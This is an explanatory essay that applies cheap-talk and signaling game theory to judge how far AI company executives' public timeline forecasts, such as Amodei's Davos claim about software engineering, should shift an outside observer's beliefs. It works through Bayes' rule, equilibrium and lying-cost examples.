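# Cheap talk and interested forecasters: how much AI executives' timeline claims should move an outside observer

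## Forecasts from people who gain by being believed

A timeline claim is a prediction of when AI will reach a particular level of capability. The heads of AI companies often make such claims in public about systems far more capable than today's. They know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform. But their companies' share price, recruitment and treatment by governments depend partly on what other people expect of AI. This makes them interested forecasters, people who gain or lose by what others believe about the event they forecast. Economists have studied the same problem in job applicants, stock analysts and company managers, and have worked out when a listener can learn something from a speaker with a stake in the answer.

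At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the world might be six to twelve months away from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". He said "I don't know" just before this, according to the Forum's transcript. He argued that models good at coding and AI research help to build the next generation of models, which makes each cycle faster, although chip manufacture and training time limit the speedup. Fortune (2026) printed the same hedged wording. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) left out the word "most", which made his guess sound stronger.

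The moderator pointed out on stage that Anthropic was raising money at an extraordinary valuation. In November the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An investor who expects Claude to do most of a software engineer's job within a year will presumably pay more for those shares than one who doesn't. This doesn't show that Amodei shaded his forecast, but an observer who only wants to know when Claude will be able to do that work has to decide how much weight to give his forecast, given that he gains if investors believe it.

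### Senders, receivers and cheap talk

In the economists' models, the sender has information and speaks, and the receiver listens, forms a belief and acts on it. At Davos, Amodei was the sender, and the receiver could be a student choosing a degree, a pension fund or a government minister. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) describes a game in which the sender learns a fact about which the receiver has only a rough prior belief. The sender then picks a message, the receiver picks an action, and both get a payoff.

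Talk is cheap when the message affects payoffs only through the receiver's response. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The Davos forecast fits this definition fairly well. Amodei paid nothing to make it, he owes nobody anything if it proves wrong in January 2027, and no one in the hall could check it.

Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose that with high ability, Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which would bore her. With low ability, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which would stress her,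 and 1 from the undemanding one. She then has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask about her ability, believe her answer and give her the job that suits her.

In a second version of the example, only one number changes. The demanding job pays better and Rayco can't monitor it well, so a less able Sally also gets 2 from it. Both kinds of Sally will now say "my ability is high", so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It still puts even odds on her being able, and its best move is to offer the undemanding job. The able Sally loses most. She gets 0 despite telling the truth, because a less able Sally would have said the same thing. An executive who sincerely thinks AI will transform the economy in two years may be in much the same position.

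The two cases differ in the sender's bias, the gap between the belief the sender wants the receiver to hold and the belief the facts warrant. An able Sally has no bias in either case, while a less able Sally has none in the first and a large one in the second.

A listener can't just subtract an executive's bias. If listeners routinely added two years to every executive's date, an executive who wanted them to believe 2029 would say 2027, and the correction would stop working. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of speaking and interpreting in which neither side gains by changing its own part. One equilibrium that always exists in cheap talk, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4*, is babbling, in which the sender's words have no connection to the facts and the receiver ignores them. Whether a more informative equilibrium exists depends on how far the two sides' interests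 overlap.

Farrell and Rabin concede that, in practice, speakers lie less, and listeners question them less, than the theory suggests they should. They advise listeners to start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say how much a message should change a belief, economists use Bayes' rule. In Sobel's version, the receiver's new belief in a fact is the prior probability of that fact, times the chance that a sender who knows it would send this message, divided by the overall chance of hearing the message. When there are only two possibilities, say that an event is near or that it is far off, one can write the rule out for each and divide one line by the other. The overall chance of the message cancels, which leaves:

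P(near | claim) / P(far | claim) = [P(near) / P(far)] × [P(claim | near) / P(claim | far)]

The odds that the event is near, after hearing the claim, are the odds before hearing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of hearing the claim if the event is near, divided by the probability of hearing it if the event is far off.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Before Davos, a listener gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model will do most of a software engineer's work by January 2027. She thinks that if this is true, an executive in Amodei's position has a 90% chance of saying so in public. How much she should change her estimate after hearing him say it depends on how likely he would be to say it if it were false.

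| Chance of the claim if the event is far off | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 9% | 10 | 5 to 2 | 71% |

In the top row, the observer learns nothing, even if the executive is sincere and turns out to be right. His statement is evidence that the event is near only if he is more likely to make it when the event is near than when it is far off. Likewise, his confident tone is evidence only if he would have sounded less confident had the event been far off.

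The rule also applies when an executive doesn't make the claim. If a listener expects enthusiasm, its absence should change her belief more than its presence would. In the 60% row, the chance that he declines to make the claim is 10% if the event is near and 40% if it is far off. That ratio of 1 to 4 lowers her belief from 20% to about 6%, while the claim would have raised it by only seven points.

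None of this applies unless the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and there is some evidence that AI companies do. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got deep access to Anthropic to study how much the company's own models speed up its research. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed, but that the unreleased models made this hard to maintain. So AI companies do seem to have private information, but it is mostly about the present, and executives still have to extrapolate from it to a date, as everyone else does.

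### Slant, over-optimism and honest error

A timeline claim can be wrong because the speaker slants it, because the speaker is sincerely too optimistic, or because even a careful reading of the evidence gives the wrong answer. One claim can contain all three errors. Suppose an executive says 2027 but privately expects 2028, a detached person with the same internal evidence would say 2031, and the event happens in 2030. The claim is three years too early. Slant made it one year earlier and over-optimism made it three years earlier, but the evidence pointed one year too late, which offset one of those four years.

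AI executives can be over-optimistic without being dishonest. People who thought powerful AI was a century away had little reason to found a company to build it, so the executives the public hears from are partly selected for believing that it is close. It's hard to say how large this effect is.

A liar and a true believer can have the same effect on the odds calculation, because both are likely to say "soon" when the event is far off. They differ in what would make their claims more reliable. The threat of a lawsuit or public embarrassment may restrain someone who is shading the truth, but it does little to restrain someone who believes every word and will happily bet his own fortune on it. Models of cheap talk mostly deal with slant. They assume a sender who knows the facts and chooses what to report, so a listener who relies on these models has to allow separately for the other two kinds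 of error.

Honest forecasters can also underestimate progress, which is the opposite of the error sceptics expect. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Less than two months later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours on that measure, up from about five for the previous leader. She was right not to take the estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she still judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's study of Anthropic also surprised people by finding more acceleration than they expected. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt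 had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

I.e. discounting an executive's date until it matches the outside consensus isn't automatically safe, since the outsiders make mistakes too.

### "AGI", "powerful AI" and "end to end"

Listeners often don't know which event a timeline claim is about, though the reasoning above assumes they do. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition. Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works autonomously for long periods.

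Speakers at the Davos session and on the podcast that carried it used at least three different thresholds for AI capability. The moderator reminded Amodei of his earlier forecast that by 2026 or 2027 a model could do everything a human could "at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields", and he replied that he didn't think the forecast would turn out to be far off. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive capabilities will exist by the end of the decade, and he counts working robotics as part of AGI. Benjamin Larsen, who leads AI safety work at the Forum, used his introduction to describe a system that performs tasks requiring human-like cognition in a range of digital settings, and said some systems can already do that to some extent.

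Part of the gap between the two executives' dates, which Hindustan Times presented as starkly different views, may come from how they define AGI and how they express probability. Two people who agree that software will match the best scientists in 2028 and that robots will catch up in 2032 may still give different dates for "AGI", one saying 2028 and the other 2032. Similarly, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2030 can truthfully say that it "might" come by 2027 or that the odds are even by 2030, and the two statements will sound like a disagreement. Hassabis attached a probability to his date and Amodei mostly didn't. They do still disagree, which Amodei put down to how fast AI can take over the coding that goes into building AI, while Hassabis thought one or two ingredients might still be missing.

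The narrower claim about software engineers has this problem too. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses execution, but that better models alone won't compress the other two. If "end to end" means execution, Amodei's forecast looked good by the autumn. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a report from Anthropic's own institute in which AI agents were, by August, working about six times as many hours as the employees directing them.

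If Amodei's forecast means the whole job, it looked poor. Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026) relays an interview with Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. He expected software engineering jobs to start disappearing before the end of the year, but said the people in them would still work with designers and decide what gets built. Employment figures don't settle whether Amodei was right, because he was talking about what a model can do, not whom companies will hire. At Anthropic, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% while total technical hiring kept growing.

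Vague wording also pushes the likelihood ratio towards one. A speaker who could defend "most, maybe all" under almost any outcome can say it safely whether the event is near or far off. A listener therefore has to decide what would count as the event before she multiplies her prior odds by the ratio.

### Five views of what the claims are worth

People who have thought about interested speakers disagree about how much a listener should believe them. The bleakest view is that executives want the public to hold the same belief whatever the facts are, so their timeline claims carry no information. A milder view is that their interests partly overlap with the listener's, so a vague message such as "years, not decades" can be informative even though the exact date is exaggerated. Others rely on reputation, because an executive who expects to make more forecasts to an audience that remembers the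 old ones has a reason to stay close to the truth. Others ignore what executives say and watch what they do, since spending or giving up a great deal makes sense only for someone who really holds the belief. The strictest approach is to give weight only to what outsiders can check, such as test results, published evidence and forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

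## The view that executives' timeline claims carry no information

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who once sold an AI company to Uber, thinks people should stop listening to AI executives' predictions. *Promises are cheap* argues that the heads of big technology companies have noticed that making promises "costs them nothing". Marcus's main example is Tesla, which he says trades at nearly 400 times its earnings because Elon Musk is so good at hype. He thinks Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft now do the same. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he advises readers, "Don't take them seriously", because outlandish claims are "practically in the job description".

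Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, add that the term "AGI" is vague enough to suit whoever is raising the money. They quote Masayoshi Son, who runs the investment company SoftBank, saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon". He said it at a January 2025 press conference announcing Stargate, a huge investment in AI infrastructure.

On this view, the head of a company that needs to raise billions of dollars can't easily tell investors that AGI is thirty years away, even if he believes it, because they would take their money elsewhere. He will say AGI is close whether or not he believes it, so his claim is no evidence of when AGI will arrive.

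### Why "soon" can't raise the listener's belief

Economists can prove a version of this view under certain assumptions. Suppose AGI is either near or far off, and the executive knows which. Whichever is true, he is equally keen for the listener to think "near" is as likely as possible. Economists call such preferences state-independent because they don't depend on the facts. The listener knows all this, and the executive's claim is cheap talk, meaning that making it has no direct consequences for him, whether it is true or false.

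Suppose the listener initially sees a 30% chance that AGI is near. She half trusts the executive, assuming he will say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI is near and 30% of the time if it is far off. Out of 100 cases, she expects to hear "soon" 27 times when AGI is near and 21 times when it isn't. Hearing "soon" would therefore raise her belief to 27/48, or about 56%. Hearing "not soon" would lower it to 3/52, or about 6%.

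If an executive who knows that AGI is far off admits it, the observer's probability that AGI is near falls to 6%. If he says "soon", it rises to 56%. So he says "soon" every time, as does the executive who knows that AGI is near. Her assumption about how he talks was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her probability stays at 30%.

The proof doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose that in some equilibrium two of the messages the executive sends leave the listener with different beliefs. He would never send the one that leaves her with the lower belief, whatever the facts are, so every message he does send must leave her with the same belief. Her beliefs after each message, weighted by how often she hears it, must also average out to the belief she started with. (With the half-trusting numbers, 48% of 56% plus 52% of 6% is 30%.) If they are all the same and they average 30%, they are all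 30%.

Inventing stronger words doesn't help him. If "very soon" convinced people more than "soon", every executive would say "very soon".

### When the sender doesn't mind which message he sends

Babbling is always an equilibrium, so a sceptic has to show that it is the only one. Wolitzky gives two cases where it is. In one, whatever the sender gains, the receiver loses. In the other, the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always wants the same one, as when an executive wants an investor to buy shares.

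Even then, the investor may learn something from the executive's claims, as long as what she learns doesn't benefit him. Suppose she will buy shares only if she puts the chance that AGI is near above 50%, and she starts at 30%. The executive could make claims that move her to 20% or to 40%. He has no reason to lie, because she won't buy in either case. This exception mostly disappears when there are thousands of investors with different thresholds, because each percentage point he adds to their estimates then persuades some of them to buy.

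*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that, in general, a sender with state-independent preferences can convey information only if he is indifferent among all the messages he uses, since otherwise he would drop the ones that benefit him less. It also shows that this condition leaves more room for honest communication than one might expect.

In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be the good one, and will pass one only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. If he believed whatever it told him, it would always recommend the second.

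Suppose instead that the think tank recommends the second reform whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. That recommendation is right three times in four, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing the reform and rejecting it. He passes it half the time, which is worth 1 to the think tank on average. When the think tank recommends the first reform, it is always right, so he always passes it, which is also worth 1. Because the think tank has made its favourite recommendation less reliable, it no longer gains by sending one message over the other, so both are credible and the lawmaker learns something from each.

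However, this trick needs at least two reforms. Lipnowski and Ravid show that if there is only one, neither side can do better than with no communication. An executive whose whole message is "AGI is near, so invest" is in this position.

Real timelines have more than two possible dates, and Lipnowski and Ravid show that some informative equilibrium exists whenever there are three or more possible states. For example, suppose AGI will come in 2028, 2032 or 2036, with equal chances, and the executive only wants the listener's average date to be as early as possible. He could say "2032" when that is the truth, and "either 2028 or 2036, depending on one breakthrough" when it isn't. Her average date is 2032 after either message, so he gains nothing by lying, and she learns whether the middle date is right. But he still can't say anything that moves her average, and the average is what most people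 want to know.

These equilibria are also rather fragile. The think tank has to choose its words according to facts it doesn't care about, and Wolitzky points out that even a small extra reason to prefer one message would presumably decide what it says. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the sender cares very slightly about the facts. Some informative equilibria survive some changes of this kind, and the think tank can still get its payoff of 1. But if an equilibrium has to survive every small change, the sender can do no better than by saying nothing.

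### "Coding before robotics"

An executive may be more believable when he compares two things. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) gives the example of a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller knows how much each product is worth to the customer, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The customer also has another use for her money, worth a random amount in the same range. If the seller says nothing, she expects each product to be worth 1/2, and she buys half the time. If he tells her which one is better, she expects that one to be worth 2/3, and she buys two-thirds of the time. He wants a sale but doesn't care which product she buys, so he has no reason to lie.

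A claim such as "AI will master coding before robotics" can work the same way. It makes the listener expect coding sooner and robotics later, so an executive who benefits equally from optimism about each has nothing to gain by reversing the order.

Executives gain more from some claims than from others. A company that sells coding tools, for example, would rather have people excited about coding than about robotics. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a listener can correct for unequal stakes if she knows what they are. In another of their examples, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, and it gains four times as much from exaggerating the first as from exaggerating the second. Its audience reacts only a little when it plays up the first and a lot when it plays up the second, so the network gains nothing by being dishonest. In the extreme case, a company with no stake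 in robotics can't persuade anyone that automated coding is close, but people can believe what it says about robots.

This only slightly weakens the sceptics' main point. When the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's beliefs about each topic, comparisons can reveal almost everything except that sum, which stays the same whatever the sender says. So an executive can credibly say what will come first, but not that all of it is close.

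Comparisons also depend on the listener knowing the speaker's stakes. Steg and colleagues cite a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that even slight uncertainty about the speaker's preferences eliminates every informative equilibrium in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's class of games. This is a serious worry for AI claims because outsiders know only roughly what an executive gains from a forecast. Chakraborty and Harbaugh do find exceptions, for instance when the speaker has one of a few possible biases and knows about a larger number of topics.

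### Whether executives all say the same thing

Executives give different dates for advanced AI, even though one would expect them all to give the most exciting date they could get away with if they wanted the public to believe it was near and faced no penalty for exaggerating. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Anthropic predicted powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI within the next couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Hassabis, whose own dates have shifted, said 2029 or 2030 in an interview covered in NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline*.

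Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips everyone else is buying, is even harder to fit into the pattern. R&D World reports that he said AGI had already arrived, but he meant only an AI agent that could make a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. When Altman and Musk later said that the singularity (the point at which humans can't keep up with AI improving itself) had arrived, Huang dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

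Executives give different timelines, so the crude version of the view, in which they all make the same claim, is wrong. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of AGI, but probably not all of it.

Cheap-talk theory predicts less than the crude version of this view does. A speaker whom everyone ignores doesn't care what he says, so he might name any date. The theory rules out only a connection between his words and the facts. Disagreement among executives in the same month can't show such a connection, since they are all talking about the same world. If one executive's date changed when the evidence changed, that would be stronger evidence of a connection.

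The way Musk's dates have moved helps the sceptics. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the same forecast with the date quietly pushed back, which is a little unfair because the two forecasts describe different things. But the first deadline was 20 months away when he spoke and the second was 16 months away, roughly as they would be if he said "the end of next year" whatever was happening.

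Sceptics also reply that executives who disagree may be giving different dates because they want different things. Suppose that, whether AGI is near or far off, the head of a start-up says "two years" because he needs investors, and the head of a laboratory inside a profitable company says "five years" because he does not want to alarm regulators. A listener who compares the two dates can learn which executive needs money but nothing about when AGI will arrive.

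This view has some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that the companies investing the most often make the most aggressive claims. Google is an exception, since the review lists it among the biggest spenders, yet Hassabis gives a later date than Anthropic. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that vague promises about the distant future keep investment flowing because nobody can check them yet, and that broad promises leave room to change the story after a disappointment. On this account, a date that keeps moving is what we should expect from hype.

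This reply can explain too much. If an early date shows that an executive is raising money and a late date shows that he is placating regulators, no date could count against the view. To test it, a sceptic would have to state in advance which dates each interest would predict, then check whether executives' dates follow their interests or the evidence.

The view also requires the listener to be certain that the executive would say "soon" regardless. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that he says "soon" only when it's true. Hearing him say it then raises her probability that the claim is true from 30% to 32%. If she thinks the chance is 50%, her probability rises to 46%. "No information" is therefore a good approximation only when she deeply distrusts the executive.

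### Ignoring a claim and believing the opposite

The babbling argument doesn't support treating an executive's optimism as a sign that AGI is far away, though people who are sick of hype sometimes do. A shopkeeper who calls every melon ripe hasn't given you any reason to think that this one isn't. The listener who began at 30% should therefore stay there, not drop to 5%.

The claim would count against AGI being near only if executives were more likely to make it when AGI is far off. That could happen if companies promoted short timelines most when progress was disappointing and they needed to reassure investors. If the chance of hearing "soon" were 90% with AGI far off and 60% with AGI near, hearing it would lower a listener's belief that AGI is near from 30% to 22%. But a sceptic would need evidence for that pattern, and the fact that executives have something to sell isn't enough.

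Marcus thinks Musk's forecasts are false, which goes further than ignoring them, and he says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars. But he has separate reasons for this, such as that AI systems still make things up. *Promises are cheap* cites a database of court cases in which lawyers were caught relying on AI errors. The database grew from 112 cases to 914 in under a year. This is at least evidence about AI that a listener can weigh without having any opinion about executives, though the number would also rise if more lawyers were using AI.

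Ignoring the claims may also mean reversing some of their past effect on a listener's estimate. Suppose she started with a 20% probability that AGI was close and drifted up to 30% because so many executives kept saying it was. If she now decides that they would have said so whether or not it was true, she should go back to 20%.

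## The view that the claims are informative but vague and exaggerated

The sceptics' proof assumes that an executive wants the listener to think AGI is as near as possible, whatever the facts are. But he can also lose if people expect it too soon. If AGI is coming in 2035 and his customers are sure it will be 2028, they may sign up for systems that can't yet do the job and leave angry. Suppose, then, that he wants the listener to expect AGI somewhat earlier than it will come, but not much earlier. His interests now partly overlap with hers, so he can credibly tell her some things.

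Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in every equilibrium, an interested speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. So an executive might convince people when he says "years, not decades", even though nobody should believe him if he names a month.

### Why the intervals get wider

In the version economists use most often, the fact is a number equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Here the number measures how near AGI is. As an example with invented dates, suppose the listener thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2027 (1 on the scale) and the start of 2042 (0). One year is then 1/15 of the scale.

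If the truth is θ and the listener believes a, she loses (a − θ)², so an error of two years is four times as bad for her as an error of one year. The executive loses (a − θ − b)², where b is his bias, so he wants her to believe θ + b. Suppose b is 1/20, which is nine months on this scale.

Complete honesty isn't an equilibrium, because if the observer believed every date the executive gave, he would always give one that was nine months too early. Intervals solve this by making small lies impossible. If he can say only "2027 to 2035", "2035 to 2040" or "2040 to 2042", her best guess after each message is the middle of that interval. An executive who knows the answer is 2038 would like her to believe early 2037. If he says "2035 to 2040", she will guess mid-2037, which is close. He tells the truth because the lie "2027 to 2035" would make her guess 2031, which is much too early even for him.

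The boundaries can't go just anywhere. An executive whose true date is exactly on a boundary has to be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise executives just to one side of it would switch. Say the boundary is at θ, the interval on the far side has width w and the one on the near side has width v. The two messages lead her to believe θ − w/2 and θ + v/2. He wants θ + b, so he is indifferent when both are equally far from it:

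b + w/2 = v/2 − b, which gives v = w + 4b.

So each interval is 4b wider than the last, going from the farthest dates to the nearest. With b = 1/20, each is three years wider. Three intervals fill the scale if w + (w + 4b) + (w + 8b) = 1, which makes the first one 2/15 wide and puts the cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 24b, or 1.2. In dates, the intervals are 2040 to 2042, 2035 to 2040 and 2027 to 2035.

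The listener learns a lot from the speaker, even though he would lie to her if he could. Hearing him reduces her variance (her average squared error) from 1/12, or about 0.083, to about 0.016. In years, her typical error (the square root of the variance) falls from 4.3 to 1.9.

Even with only two intervals, 2w + 4b must equal 1, so w is positive only if b is below 1/4. Once the bias reaches 1/4 of the scale, or three years and nine months, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the claims convey no information.

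| Executive's bias | Widths of the intervals, from far to near | What the nearest message means | Listener's typical error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years | 2027 to 2032 | 1.1 years |
| 9 months | 2, 5 and 8 years | 2027 to 2035 | 1.9 years |
| 3 years | 1.5 and 13.5 years | 2027 to mid-2040 | 3.7 years |
| 3.75 years or more | 15 years | 2027 to 2042 | 4.3 years |

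The executive doesn't gain from any of this on average. The listener knows his bias and allows for it, so her beliefs are right on average. Wolitzky shows that the executive's expected loss is the variance remaining in her beliefs plus b². Before learning the facts, he too would therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most messages.

The result has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired part of the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*. However, the limit of 1/4 applies only if the sender speaks once. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) show in *Straight Talk* that several rounds of conversation do better than a single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. So in principle, a long exchange could reveal something even if the executive's bias were about five years.

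### Precise about "far" and vague about "near"

An executive with a bias towards "near" can be quite precise when AGI is far off. In the nine-month example, he can convince the listener that AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2042. But if it will arrive in 2028, he can convince her only that it will come before 2035. The listener has good reason to believe him when he says something that doesn't suit him, but he would also like to say "near" when AGI will arrive a bit later.

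Amodei guessed at Davos that an AI model might do most of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Under the cheap-talk model, a listener can't infer his precise estimate from this, since an executive who expected it in two or three years might have said the same. The listener should conclude only that he thinks it will happen in the nearer part of the plausible range.

The pattern isn't universal. In Pei's (2015) *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, the sender must spend resources to acquire information, and a sender with an upward bias can be more precise about high values. That could apply to an AI company that spends heavily on measuring whether a breakthrough is close but has little reason to work out whether the date is 2039 or 2041.

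### When lying has a price

In the analysis so far, the executive loses nothing by naming a false date. In practice, lying may trouble his conscience, require effort to produce consistent figures, or expose him to a lawsuit. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost of lying that rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. In his main example, this cost is k times the square of the gap between the sender's claim and what he knows to be true.

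Suppose the bias is three years and nine months, so that cheap talk would reveal nothing. Let k be 1, which means that misstating the date by a year hurts the executive as much as leaving the listener's belief a year from where he wants it. Putting these numbers into Kartik's formulas gives roughly this:

| Date the executive knows | Date he claims | What an informed listener concludes |
|---|---|---|
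| 2042 | 2042 | 2042 |
| 2039 | 2036 | 2039 |
| 2036 | mid-2032 | 2036 |
| 2034 | mid-2030 | 2034 |
| any date from 2027 to early 2032 | 2027 | some time from 2027 to early 2032 |

The executive who knows the true date is 2036 says mid-2032, and a listener who understands his incentives works her way back to 2036. The lie harms him without misleading her. But he can't just stop exaggerating, because in an industry where everyone exaggerates, she would take an honest 2036 to mean that he knew it was 2039.

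Suppose each extra year of exaggeration hurts an executive more than the last. At some point he stops exaggerating further, and an observer can correct his date by adding a fixed number of years to it. The same correction fails under cheap talk, where exaggeration carries no penalty.

An observer can't fully correct for exaggeration at the top of the scale, where the claimed dates are earliest. An executive who knows that AGI will arrive in 2029 would like to exaggerate by more than three years, but he can't claim a date earlier than the earliest one on the scale. So everyone who knows a date before about early 2032 makes the same claim. Kartik proves that some such bunching occurs however large the lying cost is, as long as the scale has a top.

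The amount of bunching depends on k. At k = 1, the listener's typical error is only about ten months. At k = 0.1, every executive who knew a date before about 2040 would say "2027", and the listener would learn very little. Kartik also finds that when the bias b is 1/4 or more, claims carry some information only if k is greater than b − 1/4. For a bias of seven and a half years, half the scale, k would have to be above 1/4.

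The similar early dates from Anthropic and OpenAI's Greg Brockman look like this bunching, but they aren't proof of exaggeration, because two honest companies looking at the same evidence would also give similar dates. The bunching does mean a listener shouldn't read much into whether an executive says one year or two.

Penalties for lying also give a reason to doubt that executives and listeners are stuck in a babbling equilibrium. Kartik's (2004) *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* shows that even a tiny penalty for misreporting rules out babbling whenever a more informative equilibrium is available. If the listener ignored the executive with a nine-month bias, she would keep guessing mid-2034, the middle of the range. If he knew the answer was 2042, he would want her to believe early 2041, so he would much rather she knew the truth than guessed mid-2034. He could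 tell her with an unusually late forecast, because an executive who knows the date is late is penalized least for giving one.

In the same paper, Kartik separates a formal report, which has consequences for the sender if falsified, from informal remarks, which have none. His example is a sales agent who hands in a forecast of demand and adds, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." When the consequences of lying are small, every agent may hand in the same rosy forecast, with all the information in the remarks. Amodei said "I don't know" just before his guess at Davos. That hedge may be more informative than the date if he says it only when he is unsure, but it is uninformative if he says it every time.

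### When some listeners believe everything

In the models so far, the speaker doesn't fool the listener. But some of the millions of people who hear executives' timeline claims take the dates at face value. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a sender who cares about the average response of an audience in which only some people are credulous. In one equilibrium, the sender exaggerates by his bias divided by the share of the audience that is credulous.

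With a nine-month bias and an audience that is one-quarter credulous, the executive exaggerates by three years. If he knows the answer is 2035, he says 2032. The credulous quarter believe him, and everyone else works out that it is 2035. The average belief is then nine months too early, which is exactly what he wants, so he has no reason to exaggerate further.

The executive exaggerates more when fewer people are credulous. If only a tenth of the audience believed him, he would have to exaggerate by seven and a half years to shift the audience's average estimate by nine months, and those who did believe him would be badly misled. Sophisticated listeners would be no worse off, provided they knew what share of the audience was credulous.

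This changes who would want to fix the problem. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker's bias limits how much he can communicate and gains him nothing on average, so a bank, for example, would want to separate its analysts from its dealmakers without being told to. Kartik and colleagues point out that when some investors are credulous, the bank can profit from misleading them and may keep the conflict of interest. That could justify forcing the bank to separate its analysts from its dealmakers. AI companies have a similar reason not to look for a more detached person to announce their timelines.

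The result relies on the scale having no upper limit, which suits a share price better than a timeline. An executive who knows the answer is 2030 can't exaggerate by seven and a half years, because that date has already passed. Like the executives in the previous example, he has no earlier dates left to claim, so even the sophisticated listeners can't tell exactly what he knows.

### When the listener doesn't know the speaker's motives

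A listener often can't tell whether an executive is promoting his company or saying what he thinks. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, study this problem with financial analysts, whose interests may or may not match the investor's. They show that any doubt about an analyst's motives makes full disclosure impossible and leads analysts to report in broad categories, like those that brokerages use to rate shares.

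Kartik and colleagues' most useful finding for AI timelines is that, under certain conditions, an analyst with honest motives can credibly give bad news but never good news. They explain that a biased analyst has no interest in admitting that things look bad, so anyone who admits it must be honest.

The listener from the previous section gave the executive a 50% chance of saying "soon" only when it was true. Hearing "soon" raised her belief that AGI was near from 30% to 46%. Hearing "not soon" would have moved her belief further, to zero, because only an honest executive would say that, and only if AGI were far off.

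The claim also changes what the listener thinks of the executive. After he says "soon", her estimate of the chance that he is a straight talker falls from 50% to about 23%, because a straight talker says it only 30% of the time and a promoter always does. Even an honest executive with good news therefore leaves his listener less sure of his honesty and still thinking that AGI is more likely to be far off than near.

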